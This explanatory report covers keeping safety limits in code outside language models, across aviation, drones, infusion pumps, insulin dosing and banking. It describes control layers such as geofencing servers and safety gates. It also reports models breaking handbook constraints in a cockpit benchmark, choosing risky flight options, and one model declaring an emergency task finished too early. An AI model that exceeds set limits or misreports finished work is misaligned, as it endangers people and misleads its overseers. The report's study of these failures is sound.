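Some of the data on an aircraft, such as runway positions and obstacle heights, comes from outside the manufacturer. RTCA's DO-200B, published in 2015, covers how organisations process this data. A national authority publishes it, a data supplier compiles it, an equipment maker packages it for a particular navigation system, and the airline loads it. The organisations agree on requirements for seven qualities: accuracy, resolution, assurance level, traceability, timeliness, completeness and format. The assurance level depends on how much harm an error could cause.

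A checksum, a short code calculated from the data, can detect accidental changes as the data passes between two organisations. The chain also needs checks against the source, because the first organisation may have measured the runway incorrectly. Much of the data changes on a fixed 28-day cycle, so everyone knows the effective date in advance. An airline that copied a duty limit from an unofficial website would have neither these checks nor advance notice of changes.

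The chain also doesn't cover case facts that the crew enters, such as the take-off weight at Melbourne.

### Who may depart from a limit

| Limit | Who sets it | Who may change it or depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| A limit in the flight manual, such as maximum take-off weight | The manufacturer, with the regulator's approval | The manufacturer, through an approved revision |
| An airline's stricter limit, such as a lower maximum crosswind | The airline | The airline, but it cannot go beyond the flight manual or the law |
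| A regulator's rule, such as a duty-time limit | The regulator | The regulator, by amending the rule or granting an exemption |

Under the general US operating rules, a captain may deviate from those rules as far as necessary to handle an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action. The FAA can ask for a written report afterwards. Decision-support software should therefore warn the captain when an action would exceed a limit and record what happened, without preventing the action.

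A language model shouldn't decide that circumstances justify departing from a limit. In *Improving Decision-Making of Civilian and Military Pilots Under Pressure*, De Morais, Giollo and colleagues gave 36 professional pilots and one small model, Phi-3-Mini, the same invented scenarios. Three involved operating an aircraft, such as whether to hold a route through a storm at the risk of structural damage. In all three, every pilot chose the safe option and the model chose the risky one. Results from one model with about 3 billion weights are weak evidence about the best models of 2026, but the proposed remedy doesn't depend on the model's quality. The researchers want to turn absolute prohibitions, such as never intentionally degrading a critical flight system, into formal rules that software around the model enforces.

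Some numbers in an aircraft handbook look like limits but aren't. The Cessna 172S handbook gives 15 knots as the crosswind in which the manufacturer has demonstrated take-offs and landings, not as an operating limitation. A flying school may adopt 15 knots as its own limit, and would then be responsible for it. If a parameter store held only "crosswind: 15 knots", the software could reject a landing that the manufacturer permits, or treat the school's rule as one that the school cannot change.

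### An assistant for drone rules

An operator planning a drone flight in Europe may have to assess its risk under a method called SORA (Specific Operations Risk Assessment). *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* (Immordino, Vaiuso and Righi, 2026) presents an assistant for this work, built with support from the Swiss aviation authority. The assistant may use only official text from EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator. The researchers divided this text by hand into passages, one for each article or piece of guidance. For each question, a search selects up to ten passages, and an open model, gpt-oss-20B, writes an answer that cites them.

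The assistant also has a more structured mode, in which the user describes the flight by choosing from fixed values for the airspace, the ground below, the drone's mass, its altitude and whether the pilot can see it. In each call, the assistant asks the model for exactly one indicator, such as the initial risk to people on the ground. The model must return a name, a value and an explanation in a fixed format. Each output is easier to check because it covers only one indicator.

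The team tested this mode on five invented operations, with ten runs for each indicator. It compared the most frequent answer with human-prepared labels.

| Indicator | Consistency across runs | Accuracy of the most frequent answer |
|---|---|---|
| Likely regulatory pathway | 83.3% | 66.6% |
| Initial ground risk | 86.7% | 80.3% |
| Initial air risk | 96.7% | 80.3% |
| Expected depth of assessment | 100% | 100% |

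These figures are rough at best. The paper describes a test of five operations, each marked right or wrong, which can only produce scores in multiples of 20%, not 66.6% or 80.3%.

In borderline cases where the rules left room for interpretation, the assistant tended to give one specific answer. Missing data wasn't the cause, since the user had supplied every input. The outputs were most reliable when they stated the conditions for a classification to apply. But the fixed format has only one field for the value, so any conditions have to go in the explanation, where software that reads only the value will miss them. Adding a separate "depends on" field would be a simple improvement.

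Asking for each indicator in an independent call also meant that the model sometimes made different assumptions about the same flight, so the indicators disagreed. Immordino and colleagues recommend a further check that the outputs are consistent with each other.

This design separates the rules from the model less than it seems to. The official text is outside the model, and code controls the format, but the model still decides which passage governs the flight, how to read it and which category results. The design has no evaluator, though it could have one for some indicators. For example, SORA takes the initial ground risk from a table, so code could look up the value if the form collected the facts that the table requires.

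The tables also pass through a language model, ChatGPT 5.2, which rewrites each one as continuous prose before the team stores it. If the model changed a threshold, the assistant would later retrieve the wrong figure and cite it as official text. If the team also stored the original cells, code could compare the prose with them.

When a question used the wording of the source, the search ranked the right passage first every time, but the cited text fully supported only half of the answers. When the search returned weak or scattered evidence, answers often left out conditions, exceptions or thresholds. A missing exception is hard for a reader to notice because the rest of the answer may be accurate.

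### Emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit

*AeroCopilotBench* tests whether models can carry out emergency procedures. Its 73 tasks cover two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44-180, and include engine failures, fires and landing gear that won't extend. The model monitors the instruments and operates switches through software tools, while an imaginary second pilot flies the aircraft.

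The tasks contain 259 safety constraints, each taken from the pilot's handbook for that aircraft. Many repeat from task to task, so there are 40 distinct ones, of three kinds:

- Some actions are forbidden under certain conditions. After an electrical fire, for instance, the model must not restore power until the fire is out.
- Some actions are forbidden throughout the task, such as restarting the engine after an engine fire.
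- Some things must happen early. After an engine failure, the model has to establish the best gliding speed within its first few actions.

A run succeeds only if the model reaches every goal and breaks no constraint. The simulator carries out forbidden actions without reporting the violation to the model, and putting a switch back afterwards doesn't cancel the breach. Twelve models attempted each task three times, for 2,628 runs in total.

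| Model | Successful runs | Runs without a breach | Tasks passed all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 72.6% | 97.3% | 53.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 99.5% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3.7-max | 58.9% | 90.4% | 50.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 96.3% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 12.3% | 79.9% | 2.7% |

The table shows five of the twelve, including the best and the worst. The test didn't include GPT-6 Astra or any Claude model.

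The models received neither the emergency procedures nor a checklist and had to rely on what they had learned in training, so the results measure performance without separation. An aircraft-specific source should prevent some of the errors they made. In four of the twelve types of emergency, at least three of the four models whose reasoning the researchers examined gave the same mistaken reason for departing from the handbook. These reasons were plausible as general aviation knowledge but wrong for that aircraft. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 40% of its runs on those tasks and 80% on a comparison set. Across the twelve models, each extra percentage point of overall success was associated with an extra 0.38 points on those tasks and 1.23 points on the rest.

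Software that only blocked forbidden actions would have prevented few of the failures. Of the 1,604 failed runs, 1,308 contained no breach, and only 20 reached every goal and failed solely because of a breach. In most of the failed runs, the model achieved the critical outcome, such as restarting the engine, but left other required steps undone. It often completed those steps in another run.

Code can help with omissions by holding the handbook's checklist and showing which steps remain. It can also prevent a task from being closed too early. In one run, Qwen3.7-max received a warning of an electrical fire and declared the task finished on its next turn. A program could have compared the warning with the checklist and kept the task open. Some constraints would be harder to enforce in a real aircraft because they depend on facts that are available in the simulator but may not appear on the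 instruments, such as whether a fire is out.

Average accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a model stays within limits. In *FLY-EVAL++*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict an aircraft's speed, altitude and attitude one second ahead, and scored the predictions with fixed rules. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 91.8% for overall accuracy, but DeepSeek-V3 scored 64.5% and Gemini 3 Pro 92.7% for safety, a measure that penalises errors in speed, altitude and rate of climb that could affect a pilot's judgement.

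### Sending commands to a drone

In a drone, the boundary usually lies between the model and the autopilot, the software that keeps the aircraft stable and carries out commands. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, put a server there and treat the language model as an "untrusted commander". The server checks each command's authorisation, requests confirmation of dangerous commands and keeps a log. It also independently of the model enforces a geofence, a line that the drone must not cross.

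The drone never left its permitted zone in 110 simulated trials designed to send it outside. If the trials were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2.7%. In the main test, eight of the eleven models completed at least 90% of the simulated flying missions. The same server also controlled three real quadcopters.

A tool description alone wouldn't provide this protection. A format check may confirm that an altitude is a number, but someone still has to supply the maximum. Ramos Silva and Burke cite a test of a different system, the Device Context Protocol, which controls small electronic devices. Ordinary format checks on the model's tool calls stopped none of 138 attempts to exceed the permitted capabilities, while a description that also declared the permitted capabilities and ranges stopped all of them.

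A 37.8-minute mission supervised by an ordinary script continued through a four-minute loss of connection because the server held the mission's state. When language models supervised the same mission, six of nine scored trials failed.

Ramos Silva and Burke trace the failures on multi-step missions largely to where information was stored. The starting point, the list of legs and the test for completion existed only in the model's conversation. The tools reported on "the mission" when they had information only about the current leg, so a model could mistake the end of one leg for the end of the whole mission. Some of these failures were therefore the fault of the tools rather than the models. The researchers conclude that the component that holds the state should also report on it.

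Enforcing a deadline requires software with the authority to act, not only to refuse the model's commands. Suppose a drone must hover for at least 30 seconds to take a measurement. If the model commands it to leave after 20, the server can refuse. But if the drone must start its return within 30 seconds and the model sends nothing, there is no command to refuse. A program below the model has to keep the time and start the return itself.

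### What EASA has proposed

EASA's rules for AI are still at the proposal stage. The agency published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, and describes it as a set of detailed specifications in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025), the proposal covers systems that learn from data and prepares for AI that assists people or works with them. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, meant to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation, would follow in 2026.

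EASA also released a draft of its third concept paper on AI on 3 June 2026, with comments open until 12 August. EASA (2026) says the draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and symbolic AI, which reasons from stated knowledge. It also extends the guidance to advanced automation, where a person may be remote or absent. EASA's announcement doesn't mention language models, but *EASA AI Concept Paper*, an unsigned essay from mefby, reports that the framework explicitly includes them. EASA listed large language models among the emerging technologies for discussion at its AI conference in September 2026.

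In a paper presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that month, EASA (2026) said that a tool may not need qualification, the formal process of showing that it is fit for its purpose, if people or other software fully and independently verify its output. If an organisation relies on the output in a safety-related activity without such verification, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk.

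An evaluator outside the model would only partly meet this test, because it checks the comparison with the limit but not the facts of the case. EASA also says that simply placing a person "in the loop" is not enough.

### The FAA's roadmap

Version I of the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* dates from July 2024, and the FAA does not appear to have issued a later version. The roadmap is a plan and sets no binding requirements.

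A neural network is hard to certify by the usual method for aircraft software, in which a designer derives detailed requirements from general ones and shows how each part of the program meets them. A network's weights come from training, and nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. An evaluator outside the model avoids this problem because an inspector can trace its 480-minute limit to a row in the FAA's flight-time table. Moving the limit into the evaluator doesn't make the model traceable, but it reduces what depends on the model.

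The FAA also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. A developer can test learned AI before use, and each new version has to go through safety assurance. For learning AI, the assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. The FAA treats this as a lower-priority research topic and expected it to remain at an early stage for more than three years.

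A language model on a provider's server is hard to fit into this scheme. The model may not learn from the airline's requests, but the provider could update it without notice, as seems to have happened with Claude Opus 4.6. The airline then couldn't show that it had assessed the version in use.

The roadmap discusses language models mainly as tools for engineers. They might help to write and test software, trace requirements and eventually look for gaps in safety reports, although they can produce false material. The roadmap rejects AI as a crew member, stating that it can perform autopilot functions but "cannot be a copilot". Responsibility stays with the designer unless the law assigns it elsewhere.

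The FAA also wants research into runtime assurance, in which separate software monitors a system's output and keeps it within a preset threshold. In its roadmap, the FAA asks why the backup shouldn't be the main system if it can guarantee safe performance. In the duty-time assistant, the evaluator already makes the decision, and the model is there because the evaluator can't parse the planner's sentence. If the inputs come from a form with fixed fields, the language model is harder to justify, and the organisation may not need one.

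### Approved uses

Neither the FAA's roadmap nor EASA's conference paper identifies a certified or approved operational use of a language model in which the limits are kept outside the model. The closest example in the regulators' material is a Lufthansa Group research project to investigate a troubleshooting assistant that uses a language model. The agenda for an August 2025 EASA event lists the project but doesn't mention an approval (EASA, 2025). Airlines may use language models in office software that needs no certificate, so unreported uses are possible.

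Aviation has gone further with other kinds of AI. According to the FAA, the latest standards for collision-avoidance systems use weighted risk models developed through machine learning instead of rules that engineers designed around particular scenarios. The learning takes place before installation, so the aircraft carries a fixed result that engineers can test. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), a US research report, still describes uncertainty about how to certify systems that depend more heavily on AI in flight.

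## How is the separation applied in medicine?

Medicine, like aviation, kept limits in separate software before language models existed. An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. Since around 2000, manufacturers have sold "smart" pumps with a drug library, a table of the minimum and maximum doses the hospital has chosen for each drug. When a nurse enters a dose, ordinary code in the pump compares it with the library. These pumps contain no language model, but records of millions of infusions show how people respond when software enforces a limit.

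A library can hold two kinds of limit:

- A hard limit stops the pump from starting the infusion, so the nurse has to change the dose or cancel.
- A soft limit produces a warning, which the nurse can override by confirming the dose.

Nurses can avoid both by running the pump in basic mode, which doesn't use the library.

### What the pump records show

*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) draws on the largest set of records, 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. All seven researchers work for Baxter, a pump manufacturer. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019) covers over 370,000 infusion starts in one American intensive care unit for newborns. *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units*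 (Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues, 2026) covers the first year of a new drug library at a hospital in Bogotá.

| Study | Infusions run without the library | Soft-limit warnings overridden | Attempts stopped by a hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souza and colleagues | 4% | 93% | 289,650 |
| Melton and colleagues | 13% | 79% (maximum doses only) | 160 (maximum doses only) |
| Narváez-Martínez and colleagues | 34% | Not reported | 5,589 |

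Hard limits stopped some attempts to program extreme doses. In Bogotá, the limit for the sedative midazolam was 15 mg an hour, and someone tried to program 200. For noradrenaline, which raises blood pressure, the highest dose attempted was 350 times the limit. In the newborn unit, the highest was 29 times the limit.

However, the number of attempts overstates the number of errors prevented. Melton and colleagues reviewed 20 of their 160 cases and found that 15 were real discrepancies. In the other five, nurses had probably entered a high rate on purpose to fill the tubing faster. Souza and colleagues count every hard-limit stop as a "good catch", even though a nurse may then switch to basic mode and give the same dose. They also had no clinical details, so they couldn't tell which catches prevented harm.

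In the large study, only about one soft-limit warning in 14 led staff to change the dose. Nurses may have been ignoring good warnings, or the limits may have been too tight for normal practice; the records don't show which. There is some evidence that tight limits cause staff to avoid the library altogether. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System*, a 2023 review, describes a hospital where departments outside intensive care bypassed the library 34% of the time. The hospital found that some limits were too restrictive and changed them.

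A limit that staff can bypass fails the reference monitor's requirement to check every attempt. Removing basic mode would fix this, but nurses would then be unable to give drugs that aren't in the library.

### Wrong doses below the limit

Loosening a limit reduces unnecessary warnings but lets more errors through. Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues (2022), in *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, tested this before a newborn unit in Helsinki began using its limits. They set each limit 10% above the highest usual dose, then deliberately programmed the pumps with the kinds of errors that staff had reported.

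| Error | Cases that caused a warning |
|---|---|
| Ten times the right rate | 32 of 32 |
| Two or five times the right rate | 38 of 64 |
| One drug's rate entered for another drug | 24 of 98 |

An error that multiplies the right dose d by k goes unnoticed when

k × d ≤ L

where L is the limit. For the painkiller fentanyl, L was 2.2 micrograms per kilogram per hour. A baby who should receive 0.5 could get 4.4 times that dose without a warning. If the hospital raised the limit to 4 to reduce warnings, the same baby could get eight times the right dose.

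This helps to explain why a study in England found similar error rates with and without smart pumps. Lyons, Furniss and colleagues (2018), in *Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions*, observed 2,008 infusions at 16 hospital trusts and found errors in 10.3% of those with smart pumps and 10.8% of those with other pumps. A third of the smart-pump infusions had no suitable entry in the library. Many of the errors, such as giving a fluid that nobody had prescribed, also had nothing to do with a maximum dose. The study's protocol, *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)*, cites an earlier survey by Husch and colleagues, who found 37 wrong rates and 14 wrong drugs and estimated that smart pumps working alone would have prevented just one of these errors.

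The English observers could have missed the pumps' main benefit, because they recorded only infusions already running. If a pump had stopped a tenfold overdose an hour earlier, they would not have seen it. Together, the studies suggest that stored limits are good at stopping rare, very large errors but poor at stopping common, smaller ones. To catch a wrong dose below the limit, the software must compare it with another source, such as the electronic prescription.

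### An insulin controller with a fixed safety layer

A language model that chooses doses can make the same kind of error. People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin and have to take it for life. Too little insulin lets their blood glucose rise, while too much can lower it enough to cause unconsciousness or death. In *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control*, Sarkar (July 2026) had language models propose insulin doses for simulated patients.

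Sarkar first trained a conventional controller by reinforcement learning. She then trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, to imitate its decisions and explain them. A separate safety layer checks every proposed dose:

u = S(â, s; ψ)

Here â is the model's proposal, s is the patient's current state, ψ (psi) is the set of limits for that patient, and u is the dose that the pump delivers. The layer S is ordinary code with two main rules:

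- It caps insulin on board, meaning insulin from earlier doses that is still working. If a proposal would exceed the patient's cap, the layer clips it to the largest amount allowed.
- It blocks extra doses when glucose is low and falling quickly, for example below 100 mg/dL and falling by more than 2 mg/dL a minute. Basal insulin, the slow background supply, continues.

Another check compares the dose with the model's explanation. If the model proposes a large dose while writing that glucose is falling rapidly, the system discards the proposal, returns to a preset basal rate and alerts a person.

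The test used 10 virtual adults and 10 virtual adolescents, each over 100 simulated days. Time in range is the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and a failure is a glucose level below 40 or above 600 mg/dL.

| Controller | Adults: time in range | Adults: failure rate | Adolescents: time in range | Adolescents: failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional therapy, with meals announced | 69.8% | 0.35% | 70.2% | 0% |
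| Reinforcement learning | 69.1% | 2.79% | 63.7% | 4.93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.5% | 1.60% | 64.3% | 1.48% |
| Qwen3 8B | 71.3% | 1.70% | 64.1% | 1.60% |

Both language models had fewer failures than the controller they imitated, but more than conventional therapy. The comparison favors conventional therapy, because its simulated patients announced each meal 20 minutes in advance, while the models received no warning. Sarkar suggests that turning doses into text smoothed out the original controller's extreme decisions. The safety layer could also explain the improvement over that controller, but she reports no run without the layer and doesn't say how often it changed a dose, so the results can't show what it contributed.

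A note to the results describes them as "synthesized from simulated clinical metrics" and cites an earlier paper, so it is unclear whether every figure comes from a new simulation. The FDA accepts the simulator as a substitute for some animal trials, but that doesn't make a controller tested on it ready for patients, and Sarkar calls the work pre-clinical.

### Does the layer make the pump immune to the model's errors?

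Sarkar writes that the safety design makes the pump "impervious to isolated LLM hallucinations". An invented case shows why this is too strong. A patient has a steady glucose of 180 mg/dL, no insulin on board and a cap of 3 units. Each unit lowers this patient's glucose by about 50 mg/dL, so one unit would bring it to 130. If the model proposes 3 units, the dose is within the cap and glucose isn't falling, so the layer allows it. Without food, glucose would head towards

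180 − 3 × 50 = 30 mg/dL

which is low enough to count as a failure in Sarkar's test. The rule about falling glucose would block further doses on the way down, but it can't remove insulin that is already in the body. The check on the explanation wouldn't help either if the model wrote, reasonably enough, that glucose was high.

Clipping can hide a much larger error here, as in the valve example. If the model proposed 30 units, the layer would reduce the dose to 3, which is still three times too much. Returning to the basal rate and alerting someone would be safer.

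The two rules also don't prevent doses that are too small. A model that kept proposing a dose of zero would never break an upper limit, however high the glucose rose. The layer also uses the same glucose sensor as the model. If the sensor reads 180 when the true level is 90, both will work from the wrong number.

If its estimate of insulin on board is right, the layer guarantees that no single proposal can push the total above the cap. This usefully limits the size of an overdose, but the remaining risk depends on how far the cap is from the right dose at that moment.

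The model also writes its explanation before the layer checks the dose. If it writes "I'm giving you 1.5 units" and the layer allows only 0.8, the patient could be told the wrong dose. Code should insert the delivered amount into the explanation after the check, as with the typed facts in the Greek grid assistant.

### Refusing dosing questions before the model runs

A developer can also keep the model from handling doses at all. *Aletheia* (Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues, July 2026), a paper from Soroti University in Uganda, describes an assistant that suggests diagnoses and tests to health workers in clinics with few doctors. The assistant runs a model with about 3 billion weights on an ordinary laptop without an internet connection.

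The team expected that a model this small would usually answer a question such as "what dose of gentamicin for a 3 kg neonate", even if instructed not to. Code therefore screens the health worker's text before the model starts and blocks requests for prescriptions, lethal doses and several kinds of drug dosing, including doses for children.

The software refuses only if the text shows signs of both a request and a hazardous subject. Screening only for drugs and amounts would block ordinary patient history, such as a note that someone gave 500 mg of an antibiotic at 06:00. The software runs the same screen before it searches its saved cases, so an old answer can't bypass it.

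The screen made no mistakes on 21 test questions that the team had held back, refusing 9 and letting 12 through. This is weak evidence that it would work in a clinic. Even if the questions were a random sample of real ones, the 9 correct refusals would be consistent with a screen that misses up to 28% of dosing requests, and the 12 correct passes with one that wrongly blocks up to 22% of harmless questions.

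Because the screen is code, it keeps working when someone replaces the model, but it will also miss the same misspelling every time. It could also miss a health worker's question such as "how much genta for this baby, 3 kilos" if none of those words are on its lists.

The screen checks the question but not the reply. The assistant's last stage offers options for managing the patient's condition, and a model could include a dose there without anyone asking for one. A second check could withhold any reply that contains an amount of a drug.

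Aletheia stores no dose limits. It avoids the problem of a wrong dose below the cap by not providing doses, so the health worker must get the dose elsewhere. A separate calculator could work it out from the child's weight and a table approved by the clinic's medical authority, without involving the model.

### Reading medical devices without controlling them

*A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (Gerlach and Fischer, 2026), a September preprint from the University of Lübeck, describes a gateway that lets a language model read hospital devices but not operate them. The gateway connects two standards, one that medical devices use to exchange data and one that gives language models access to data and tools. The model can read measurements and alarms from a patient monitor or a ventilator. It can also propose a new setting, which the gateway checks and records but does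 not apply.

Suppose the model proposes setting a ventilator's oxygen to 45%. The gateway checks that the proposal targets the right device, that the value is between 21% and 100%, and that the device data are valid and recent. In one test, it rejected a proposal because the reading was more than five seconds old. If the proposal passes, the gateway marks it as accepted for a dry run and waits for human approval. Before recording an approval, it repeats the checks and rejects the proposal if the device's state has changed. Even an approved proposal has no effect on the ventilator.

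The property that Gerlach and Fischer wanted is simple to write. For every request q,

W(q) = 0

where W(q) is the number of commands that q sends to a device. A counter stayed at zero when they read all 12 of the gateway's data sources and tried seven valid and invalid tool calls. They describe this as a set of checks and not a proof of the whole program.

Five models each attempted 28 question-answering tasks about the device data three times, and passed 414 of the 420 cases. In three of the six failures, the model correctly wrote that no alarm was active but set the "active alarm" field to true. Software reading only that field would have received the wrong answer. A program with no language model passed all 28 tasks, so a hospital wouldn't need a model for questions this predictable.

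All the devices were simulated, and Gerlach and Fischer claim only that the gateway sends no commands. A doctor who read a wrong summary could still change the ventilator by hand. The oxygen range also offers little protection to an individual patient. It runs from 21%, which is ordinary air, to 100%, which is pure oxygen, so it rejects impossible settings but allows those that are wrong for that patient.

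### Are fixed limits too coarse for individual patients?

A limit that suits most patients can be wrong for a particular patient. In the newborn unit that Melton and colleagues studied, a single patient caused 75% of all warnings in one month, including all 415 warnings for the painkiller hydromorphone. The Helsinki team used only soft limits because intensive care patients sometimes need more than the usual maximum.

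A coarse limit can flag a justified exception as an error, and people can make the same mistake. In the English study, a doctor prescribed an antibiotic to be given over three hours because the patient's kidneys were weak. The nurses, who hadn't read the reason in the patient's notes, assumed that this was an error and gave the drug over the usual three to five minutes.

Hospitals can use two limits. A hard limit can be set well above any dose a patient is likely to need and still stop an attempt to give 200 mg an hour instead of 15. A tighter limit can depend on the patient, but this requires more data, and someone must be responsible for each extra value.

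The insulin sensitivity factor is a good example. It states how far one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose, and software uses it to calculate a correction:

dose = (glucose − target) / sensitivity

With a glucose of 200 mg/dL, a target of 120 and a sensitivity of 50, the dose is (200 − 120)/50 = 1.6 units, before subtracting any insulin still working.

Like weight, insulin sensitivity describes the patient's body, but it can't be measured directly, and it changes with illness and exercise. The number in the software is an estimate that a clinician chose, usually with the patient, after weighing the risks of high and low glucose. It is therefore an owner-governed parameter, and the store should record who set it, when they set it, and when it is due for review. The safety layer in Sarkar's design relies on values like this one, so if the sensitivity is wrong, the layer may enforce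 the wrong cap even when it works as designed.

### Letting a value adapt within bounds

A value that changes with the patient's condition may go out of date between appointments, so its owner can let software adjust it within a range. Suppose the clinician sets a sensitivity of 50 and allows values from 40 to 60. The correction for a glucose of 200 can then vary only between 1.3 and 2.0 units. If recent readings suggest a sensitivity of 35, the software uses 40 and flags the setting for the clinician to review.

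The range has to stay tied to the value that the clinician approved. If the software could instead move up to 10% from its own latest value each week, five reductions would take the sensitivity from 50 to

50 × 0.9⁵ = 29.5

and the same correction would rise from 1.6 units to 2.7, although every weekly change had been within bounds.

Commercial automated insulin systems adapt within set limits, using conventional algorithms instead of language models. Tandem's Control-IQ, for example, starts from the basal rates and correction factor in the patient's settings, then raises or lowers delivery based on predicted glucose, within limits built into the software. Insulet's Omnipod 5 also uses recent insulin use to update its estimate of the patient's daily insulin needs. The manufacturer is responsible for the algorithm and its built-in limits, and the regulator reviews both. The clinician and patient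 choose the personal settings.

A language model could read a patient's diary and suggest that the sensitivity needs changing. To keep the separation, that suggestion should go to the clinician, or to an approved algorithm that uses measured glucose and insulin. ClinGuard's declared ranges and the FDA's predetermined change control plans are based on the same idea.

### The FDA's guidance on decision support

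In the United States, some decision-support software is not legally a medical device and so escapes the FDA's rules for devices. The exemption comes from a law of December 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance issued in January, explains how the agency interprets it. Software has to meet four conditions, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) set out between them:

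1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a healthcare professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition, or makes recommendations about them.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

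Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the guidance doesn't specifically mention artificial intelligence. The conditions therefore don't address whether a limit is inside or outside a language model.

Separation could still make the fourth condition easier to meet. Suppose software warns a doctor that 12 mg of a drug exceeds the 10 mg ceiling for a patient with weak kidneys. If the ceiling is stored outside the model, the software can show the ceiling, who set it, the kidney test it depends on and the comparison with the dose. A system such as MedDEx could likewise show the path it took through a guideline. If a model had produced the warning by itself, the doctor would have only the model's explanation, which might not match how it reached the answer.

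The doctor also needs to be able to review the basis for the model's part. If the model took the kidney result from a long clinical note, the software should link to the sentence containing it, because a correct ceiling doesn't help if it is applied to another patient's result.

Software that meets the fourth condition can still be regulated as a device. Sarkar's controller analyses a stream of sensor readings and delivers insulin without waiting for a professional, so it would almost certainly count as a device, however clearly it displayed its limits. The Lübeck gateway sends no commands, but it might fail the first condition too if a company used it to analyse signals from patient monitors.

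### The discussion paper on generative AI

The FDA's second document, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, deals with generative AI directly. The agency published it as a discussion paper on 18 August 2026 and is accepting comments until 19 October. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't communicate any regulatory expectations.

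The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices proposes judging the risk of each function on two scales, how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the first scale as running from information that doesn't direct anyone, through information that directs an action, to supervised and then fully autonomous action.

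Moving a limit outside the model doesn't make an insulin controller less autonomous, because the pump still acts without a person's approval. It may reduce the harm that a wrong output can cause, but only to the harm of the worst dose the limit allows, which in the invented case is 3 units when the patient needs one. The gateway is lower on the autonomy scale because it doesn't carry out any action, whatever range it applies to a proposal.

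Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the proposed framework may also call for stronger controls on functions that patients use themselves, because patients are less able to recognise an error. A patient reading an explanation of an insulin dose, for example, would be less able to recognise a mistake in it.

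The FDA discusses benchmarks followed by clinical confirmation for testing before release. A manufacturer with a separate evaluator could test the evaluator's comparisons exhaustively and focus the clinical work on how well the model reads records and how people use the answers. The agency also discusses monitoring after release and the use of general-purpose models inside devices. When a provider updates such a model, the stored dose limits stay the same, but the model may begin to extract different facts from the same notes. Monitoring would therefore have to check the extracted facts against the records as well as count doses above the limit.

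No manufacturer has yet taken a device through this process. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

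## How is the separation applied in banking and credit?

The law sets some of a bank's limits, and the bank's board sets others according to how much risk it has decided to take (the bank's risk appetite). Both kinds can apply to the same loan. For most loans, US law caps what a national bank may lend to one borrower at 15% of the bank's capital and surplus. For a bank with $400 million in capital and surplus, the legal limit is $60 million. If the board has also set a limit of $40 million, the lower figure applies, as with the airline's stricter flight-time limit.

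The parameter store should hold "15%" rather than "$60 million" because the bank's capital is a case fact that changes. If losses reduced that capital to $240 million, the legal limit would fall to $36 million and become the lower of the two limits.

| Value | Who sets it | What the bank may change |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum lending to one borrower | The law | It may set a lower limit of its own |
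| The list of sanctioned people and companies | The government | Nothing; it has to load each update |
| How closely a name must match that list before someone reviews it | The bank | The cutoff, but it remains responsible for the matches it misses |
| The loan size that needs senior approval | The bank | The amount, through its own change control |

Banks set the name-matching cutoff themselves, though it is easy to mistake for a legal limit. A bank that raises it to reduce false alarms may end up dealing with a sanctioned person whose name has an unusual spelling, which the law still prohibits.

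### Gates that decide before the model

*Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, a preprint of May 2026 from Santander's AI lab, compares two ways of applying a bank's policy. In the text condition, Llama 3.1 70B reads the policy in its prompt and chooses one of five decisions: approve, approve with conditions, escalate, defer or decline. In the mechanical condition, seven gates check the case before the model runs, and an eighth can override the model afterwards. The first gate that matches decides the case:

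| Condition, in the order of checking | Decision |
|---|---|
| Risk score above 0.9 and a sanctions flag | Decline |
| Risk score above 0.85 and at least three flags | Escalate |
| Amount above $1 million and risk score above 0.7 | Escalate |
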